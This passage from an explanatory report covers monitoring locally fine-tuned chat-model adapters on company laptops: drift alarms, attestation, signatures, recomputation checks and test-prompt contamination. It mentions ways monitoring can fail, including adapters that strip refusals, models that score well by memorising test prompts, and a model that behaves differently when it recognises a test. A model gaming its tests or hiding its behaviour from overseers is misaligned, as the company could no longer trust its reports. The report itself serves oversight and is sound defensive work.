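standard deviations above normal, where M is the number of rounds of monitoring and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For one laptop over 52 weeks, the threshold is 3.1 standard deviations. For all 104,000 tests in a year, it is 4.9, and a test would need about five times as many questions to keep its sensitivity. The betting test of Richter and colleagues allows for repeated looks at a single adapter, but each new adapter starts a new test.

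Waiting for a second alarm often takes less work. Jagtani and colleagues also require several results in a row above the threshold. If the company acts only when a laptop fails at the 5% level two weeks running, it will flag about five healthy laptops by chance and catch about 13 of the 20 drifted ones, so around 70% of the alarms will be real. This is better than any row in the table because it uses twice as much evidence. However, waiting delays action by a week, requires new prompts each time so that the chance errors are independent, and misses a fault that appears in one adapter but not the next.

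### A good average with bad laptops in it

Suppose 1,980 laptops refuse 90% of harmful requests and 20 refuse only 40%. The fleet average is 89.5%. A manager who sees only that average would probably ignore it, although the 20 laptops comply with harmful requests six times as often as the others. Kaplan's overall score hid a change in one behaviour in the same way.

Averages also miss drift when devices move in opposite directions. Jagtani and colleagues show this with a simulation in which the importance of one input rose on the devices whose data had drifted and fell on the others, leaving the average flat. They therefore use the Wasserstein distance to compare the whole distribution of scores with that of recent rounds. For two weeks with the same number of devices, the distance is calculated by sorting each week's scores, pairing the lowest with the lowest and so on, and averaging the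 absolute differences. If every laptop starts at 90%, and half then rise to 95% while the other half fall to 85%, the average doesn't move but the distance is 5 points.

Across six sets of tabular data, such as medical and credit records, their method had an average F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no missed drift and no false alarms. The best conventional detector, which tracked only the average loss, scored 0.78. Their method detected drift in 1.9 rounds on average, compared with 3.0. The tests covered only 4 to 10 devices, and the paper still reads like a draft, with placeholders for some citations.

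The method probably would not help with the 20 bad laptops. All 20 moved in the same direction, so the Wasserstein distance is 20 × 50 / 2,000 = 0.5 points, the same as the change in the average. For rare faults, the company should count the laptops below a fixed limit, such as a refusal rate of 60%. With central noise at ε = 1, a true count of 20 would usually come out between 8 and 32, which is enough to show that something is wrong.

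No analysis of the published result could identify the 20 laptops, though, because differential privacy guarantees that the result hardly depends on any one laptop. This may matter less in practice because each laptop has its own score. Software on the laptop can compare the score with the limit, run the longer test, go back to the last adapter that passed and tell the user, all without informing the company. But to find out why a model drifted, the company would need to look at the training documents. It would have to ask for volunteers, or decide in advance that certain failures are serious enough for a laptop to identify itself when it reports them. If it chooses the second option, it should tell employees before the monitoring starts.

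### Devices that drift in the same way

Most research on drift across many devices comes from federated learning, in which devices train one shared model by sending changes to its weights, rather than their data, to a server. *FedSDR* (2026), which concerns language models with LoRA adapters, uses the common term "client drift" for training runs that diverge because each device (client) has different data. The term can mislead because it refers to a problem in merging the adapters, not a measurement of how any model behaves.

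Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) show in *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* why one test on the server isn't enough. They trained a model to recognise buildings and land use in satellite images of five world regions, taken over 16 years. The mix of images changed slowly worldwide but quickly in Africa. After a major shift there in 2014, a model trained on all regions was right 48% of the time in Africa and 66% elsewhere.

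Their method, FedDrift, tests for drift on each device. A device raises an alarm if even the best available model has become worse on its new data by more than a threshold δ. Each such device first gets a model of its own, and the server then merges models that seem to have met the same change. If Lᵢⱼ is the loss (a measure of error) of model i on the data behind model j, the distance between the two is

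D(i, j) = max(Lᵢⱼ − Lᵢᵢ, Lⱼᵢ − Lⱼⱼ, 0)

Suppose the merging threshold δ is 0.10. Model A has a loss of 0.30 on its own data and 0.35 on B's, and model B has a loss of 0.32 on its own data and 0.34 on A's. The distance is the larger of the two increases, 0.05, so the server merges the models. If A's loss on a third device's data is 0.90, the distance between A and that device's model is at least 0.60, so the server doesn't merge them.

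On the satellite images, FedDrift averaged 65% accuracy, against 59% for the best earlier method. On handwritten digits, with several different changes occurring at once, it reached 93.8%, compared with 90.7% for a simpler version that put all drifted devices in one group and around 83% for methods with a single model. These experiments used small models and at most ten devices. *FedDAA* (2025) builds on the same idea and tries to separate changes in the inputs from changes in the right answers.

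Only part of this applies to the laptops. In these experiments, the devices share a model while their data drifts, and they have correct answers for measuring the drift, whereas each laptop has its own model and no correct answers for everyday work. FedDrift also sends one device's model to all the others, which Jothimurugesan and colleagues acknowledge as a privacy concern, and an adapter trained on contracts or personnel files shouldn't be shared that way. The company could instead group laptops by how their test scores changed. The models in one group might have stopped refusing requests they should refuse, and those in another might have started inventing references.

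It could also look for what the affected machines have in common. *Monitoring and Adapting ML Models on Mobile Devices* (2023) describes Nazar, a system that searches for attributes that are unusually frequent among drifting devices. If four runtime versions run on 500 laptops each and 60 of 115 alarms come from one version, about twice as many as expected, that version is the likely cause. A secure histogram with one row per version would show this without identifying anyone. The method can pick the wrong cause if nobody recorded the right one. The paper gives the example of a faulty camera lens. If lens makers aren't recorded, the software may group the devices by model or location instead. On the laptops, the missing attribute could be a shared folder of outdated templates used to train the models in half a department.

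Most federated work on language models from 2025 and 2026 is about training them. *Continual Learning with Elastic Regularization and Synthetic Replay for Federated MLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested one to four passes by each device over its own data before the server combined the results. Accuracy was highest with one pass, because longer local training made the devices' models diverge more. The company's laptops never combine their adapters, so nothing limits their divergence in this way. However, the experiment used models for text and images, so it can't show how far the laptops' adapters would diverge. There seems to be no published test of federated methods for detecting behavioural drift in chat models that each user fine-tunes.

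*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which a confirmed alarm on one device starts a round of training on all of them, even though the others may not have drifted. The company could adapt this idea by responding to a confirmed fault on one laptop with a short set of test prompts about that fault, sent to every laptop.

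### Laptops that never report

These totals describe only the laptops that report. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 laptops belong to sales staff who travel, and only half of those report in a given week, compared with 95% of the other 1,600. If 60 sales laptops and 40 others have drifted, the company receives 1,720 reports with 68 alarms and estimates that 4.0% of laptops have drifted, when the true share is 5%.

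It can correct this by weighting each report by one divided by its probability of arriving. The 30 alarms from sales then count as 60 and the 38 others as 40, which gives the right total of 100. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) analyses this kind of weighting for federated learning and distinguishes devices that never join, perhaps because they are too old for the software, from those that join but skip a round. The probability of a report is the probability that a device joins multiplied by the probability that it then reports. If 80% of a certain laptop type can run the test and half of those report in a given week, the probability is 0.4 and each report should count 2.5 times. A company that corrected only for the weekly reporting rate would give each report a weight of 2, and the error would remain however many weeks of data it collected. In Morishita's simulations, which used synthetic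 data, correcting only for skipped rounds left a gap that widened as enrolment became more uneven.

The company is better placed than the maker of a phone app, because its inventory lists every laptop, including those that never enrolled. But the weights are right only if two assumptions hold. Every type of laptop must have some chance of reporting, which rules out a site server with no outside connection. And among laptops of the same type, those that report must have drifted as often as those that don't.

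The second assumption is probably false. Goetze, Felten and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLOSS* that people may stop sharing data because they are unhappy with the model or because their data is sensitive. An employee whose model has become useless may well switch it off, which would also stop its tests. If 95% of healthy laptops report but only half of the drifted ones do, a true drift rate of 5% would appear as 2.7%, even with 20,000 laptops. In simulations by Goetze and colleagues, adding devices didn't improve a model's accuracy until they corrected for the missing ones. Their correction estimates each user's willingness to share from satisfaction ratings, and needs a device attribute that is related to satisfaction but doesn't itself affect who responds. The company would have trouble finding such an attribute and could never fully check that it met both conditions.

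Reporting a range is more honest than applying a correction that depends on such an assumption. Suppose 1,920 of 2,000 laptops have reported after four days, and 40 of them have confirmed drift. The other 80 could all be fine or could all have drifted, so the true share is between 2% and 6%, assuming no reports are deliberately false. To narrow the range, the company has to reach some of the laptops that haven't reported. If reports are anonymous, as in Meta's system, it would know how many laptops were missing but not which ones. Each laptop could therefore send a second message that identifies it and confirms that the test ran, but leaves out the score.

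## When can a device's own report be trusted?

A laptop's confirmation that it ran its test is only as reliable as the laptop itself. Suppose a laptop reports that its model refused 178 of 200 harmful requests. That number would be misleading if the runtime had failed to load this week's adapter and the untouched copy had answered instead, if the laptop had resent last week's result, or if the model had learned the test prompts from a stray log file. All three can happen by accident. The company needs to know which model the laptop had loaded, whether the test ran on that model, and whether the score describes how the model behaves for the rest of the week.

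### Hashes and signatures

The file fingerprints mentioned earlier are cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Changing a single weight changes about half of the hash's bits, so the hash can't be used to tell how an adapter has changed. The company also can't keep a list of approved hashes, because every weekly run produces a new one.

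The hash of the 4-bit base model is more useful, because it should be identical on all 2,000 laptops. This works only if the adapter stays in its own file. If the software merges the adapter into the model, the hash of the merged file changes every week too.

A digital signature adds evidence of who approved a file. The signer uses a private key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any format or size and checks their signatures. According to its page on PyPI, an index of Python software, the tool checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the model's files and compares them with the signed ones. It can also record each signing in a public log that nobody can rewrite.

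OpenSSF, the security foundation behind the project, argues that signing matters because the team that trains a model usually isn't the one that deploys it. Here, each laptop both trains and runs its model. The company can sign the base model, but only the laptop can sign a new adapter. That signature proves only that the file came from the laptop and hasn't changed since it was signed, so it would be just as valid on an adapter that removed the model's refusals.

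### Hardware attestation

Faulty or dishonest software could report the hash of one file while the runtime uses another. Attestation reduces this risk by having the device's hardware sign a statement about the software it has loaded. On a laptop with a security chip, it works roughly like this:

1. As the laptop starts, each program hashes the next one before running it. The chip combines each new hash with the value already in a register and stores the hash of the two, so later software can't remove an entry.
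2. The company sends the laptop a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.
3. The chip signs the register's value together with the nonce, using a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The company checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the register's value with the one that approved software should produce.

The nonce stops an old statement from passing as a new one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a trial of this exchange in which the checker rejected both a genuine statement presented again with a new nonce and a false result attached to a genuine statement. The trial used neither a real security chip nor the hash of a real model, so it tested the protocol more than the measurement.

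The comparison in step 4 needs a reference value, and nobody can have one for an adapter that a laptop has just trained. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by attesting the training itself. The hardware signs a record with the hashes of the original model, the training settings, the data and the finished model. A second record links the hash of the tested model to the test set and the score. If the model hashes in the two records match, the company knows, without seeing the documents, that the approved software trained the adapter and then tested it, although the documents could still have been harmful.

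For common operations on models including Llama 3.1 8B, this added less than 11% to the running time. However, it needed a server processor and a data-centre graphics processor, both with special security features.

### Attested tests on consumer devices

Ordinary attestation covers what a device has loaded. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) stresses that it "offers no guarantee over what the device subsequently computes". To cover the test as well, the test has to run inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor described earlier. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) writes such a calculation as

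r = f(x, s)

where f is a public program, x a public input, s a secret input and r the result. The hardware signs the hash of the program and a hash of x and r together. For the laptops, f would be the test program, x the prompts, s the private adapter and r the score. The program should also include the adapter's hash in the result, so that the company can later check whether the laptop is still using that adapter.

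Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran three benchmarks this way on a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to the model in the example. Their sealed environment, on a cloud server, produced 1.84 tokens per second. The same number of processor cores produced 2.04 without the seal, and a graphics processor produced 202, so most of the slowdown came from not using a graphics processor. At 1.84 tokens per second, 200 answers of 200 tokens each would take about six hours.

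Phones also have little secure memory. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the secure memory of Arm's TrustZone, the usual sealed environment on phones, at 10 to 32 MB, while a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters takes up nearly 5 GB. In tests on an Android board, running 4-bit models piece by piece inside the sealed environment made each token take almost six times as long. *AttestLLM* instead leaves the model outside, hides a watermark in every layer, and has the sealed environment check a random sample of layers. This added about 9% to the time per token.

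For Llama 3 8B, the software checks 4 of 32 layers after every 100 tokens. If someone has altered t layers, the probability that r checks all miss them is

P = [C(32 − t, 4) / C(32, 4)]ʳ

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 layers from n. With four altered layers, a single check misses them 57% of the time, but the ten checks in a 1,000-token conversation all miss them only 0.4% of the time.

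This method is a poor fit for the company because it treats fine-tuning as tampering and blocks any added LoRA adapter. It would suit the reception computers, whose model should never change. *TZ-LLM* (2025) runs a whole model inside a phone's TrustZone, but mainly to stop the phone's owner from copying the developer's weights. There seems to be no published attested behaviour test for a chat model that users fine-tune on their own laptops or phones.

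### Checking answers by recomputation

Another way to check a report is to repeat part of the work on a second machine. The answers may not match exactly, because runtimes sample tokens at random and different chips round differently. Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR, accounts for both.

Many runtimes choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total:

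zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. The noise is generated from a seed, so a checker with the same seed gets the same noise. The checker runs the prompt and the reported answer through the claimed model in a single pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer. At each position, it subtracts the reported token's total from the highest total. This gap is zero if both machines chose the same token.

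Suppose "may" scores 10.00 and "cannot" scores 10.01, and the seed adds noise of 0.50 and 0.20. At a temperature of 1, the totals are 10.50 and 10.21, so both machines choose "may" even if rounding moves a score by 0.01. If a laptop reported "cannot", the gap between the totals would be 0.29. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest machines.

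Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides ran the claimed model. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished 4-bit models from 16-bit originals almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999). Detecting smaller changes, such as storing the model's intermediate results at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A variant that compares compressed activations needed two tokens to detect a 4-bit model, but the device has to record those activations and send them with its answers.

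These tests used data-centre processors. With one Qwen model, a legitimate alternative runtime differed from the reference about as much as the lower-precision setting did, so the company's checker should use the same 4-bit file and runtime as the laptop. At temperature 0, the checker doesn't need the seed. The 200-prompt test yields plenty of material, about 40,000 tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test whether their method can tell two adapters apart. The company would have to find out how many tokens the method needs to tell this week's adapter from last week's.

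A match is good evidence that the claimed adapter produced those answers under those settings. The laptop could still use a different adapter for the user's everyday work.

### What the adapter gives away

To repeat the laptop's calculation, the server needs a copy of the adapter, and the adapter can reveal what the user trained it on. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with an adapter and its base model can tell if a particular text was in the training data. One simple clue is how much fine-tuning lowered the model's loss on that text. If the loss on a letter from a trade union falls from 2.4 to 1.7 with the adapter on, while the loss on similar letters falls only to 2.2, the user probably trained the adapter on that letter.

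The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on three datasets, with settings chosen to avoid overfitting. The attacks had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78, so a text from the training data looked more familiar than one from outside it about three times in four. Comparing against the base model, which the company has, made the attacks consistently stronger. Of four defences, only two reduced the risk while keeping the model useful: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and leaving certain layers out of the fine-tuning.

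A sealed environment on a server could test the adapter without exposing it. The laptop would encrypt its adapter so that only the program inside the environment could read it, and that program would run the test and release only the score. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system for model developers and auditors who don't trust each other, so using it for employees' adapters is an extrapolation. Testing 2,000 adapters with 40,000 tokens each would take about 72 environments as slow as theirs, or a single graphics processor running at 202 tokens per second. Employees would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and whoever wrote the program.

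Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are far too slow for this. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, so proving one 40,000-token test would take more than three years. Proofs of training are closer to practical. *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites a system whose developers report 122 to 249 seconds per LoRA training step, or 7 to 14 hours for a run of 200 steps.

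An auditor can also check fine-tuning from saved records. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that supports this for LoRA and stores only activations, gradients and the small adapter matrices at each checkpoint. But anyone who repeats a training step needs the documents used in it, which are even more sensitive than the adapter.

### When test prompts enter the training data

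Testing on a sealed server also keeps the test prompts off the laptop. Prompts that reach the laptop can enter the weekly fine-tuning run through a log, a temporary file or a report that the employee saves among other documents. The model may then score well because it has memorised the test.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much training on benchmark questions can raise a model's scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 42.5% on six maths and science benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning instead on 13,735 examples that included three copies of each benchmark. For refusal tests, the effect probably depends on what the log contains. Training on a log full of refusals would teach the model to refuse those particular requests, while training on a log of harmful answers would make it more likely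 to comply.

The company couldn't detect this from the usual training measurements because the loss falls and the scores rise just as they would if the model had really improved, as *Evaluation Blindness* points out. Searching the training folder for exact copies of the prompts would help, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that paraphrases, discussions and partial solutions can also give answers away. An email in which one employee describes the test to another could be enough.

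Public benchmarks may have leaked into the model's training data before the company downloads it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, together with their solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. If the company's base model had memorised a benchmark, a lower score after fine-tuning might only mean that the model had forgotten some of the answers.

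Rotating the prompts limits the damage. A pool of 10,000 prompts lasts 50 weeks if all laptops receive the same 200 new ones each week and delete them afterwards. New prompts may be harder than old ones, so the untouched copy has to answer them too. The company should also withhold some prompts entirely until it suspects a leak. Suppose it then gets these results, with 200 prompts in each column:

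| | Refuses prompts used before | Refuses withheld prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched copy | 90% | 90% |
| Fine-tuned model | 95% | 80% |

Both sets are equally hard for the untouched copy, so the fine-tuned model has probably learned the old prompts. The 15-point gap is well beyond chance, since a comparison of this size reliably detects gaps of about 9 points.

A test can lose its value even if none of its prompts enter the training data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) compares repeated use of one benchmark to overfitting. If the company keeps choosing whichever training recipe scores best on the same 200 prompts, it will end up with a recipe that suits those prompts. The company should use one set of prompts to choose the recipe and another to check the laptops.

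Even when the test prompts are withheld, the laptop may run the model differently in everyday use. The signed report should therefore include hashes of the system prompt, chat template and sampling settings. The laptop could also send the hash of its loaded adapter at random times during the week, so that the company can check that it matches the adapter it tested. Neither measure would detect a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

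### Who controls the device?

How much of this is worthwhile depends mainly on who controls the software.

| | Company laptop | Personal phone | Open-weight model run by a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the software | The company | The owner and the phone's maker | Whoever downloaded the model |
| Best practical evidence | Attested software, adapter hashes and withheld prompts | A voluntary report from an app | An attested audit or recomputation, if the operator agrees |
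| Main gap | Harm that the prompts don't cover | Changes by someone with full control of the phone | No evidence at all if the operator refuses |

On a managed laptop, the company installs the software and can deny employees permission to change it. Most false reports will probably come from faults such as an adapter that didn't load. Hashes and a signed test program should catch many of these faults. The company could reserve the sealed server for laptops with suspicious results and for a small random sample of the others.

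A personal phone is different because its owner can alter the software and has physical access to the device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that sealed environments need more research on tamper-proofing before they can withstand people with unsupervised physical access. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims. An employer also has a much weaker case for inspecting an adapter trained on someone's private messages. The employer could accept scores that owners volunteer as evidence about phones in general, but it should send any task that depends on a safe answer to the production model on its server.

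The maker of an open-weight model usually has no contact with the people who run it. Those people can use a signature to confirm that they downloaded the published file, but the signature sends nothing back to the maker and doesn't cover versions they fine-tune afterwards. Outsiders can sometimes check a public service. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 to each of five services offering Llama 3.1 8B. One service's answers were close to the 16-bit reference's and another's were close to an 8-bit version's, as each had advertised. The other three differed more, but two used an older chat template and system prompt, so the difference wasn't evidence of a worse model. If an operator has fine-tuned the weights, the same check can show that the model is no longer the original, but an outsider can't verify which model replaced it without the new weights or an attested audit.
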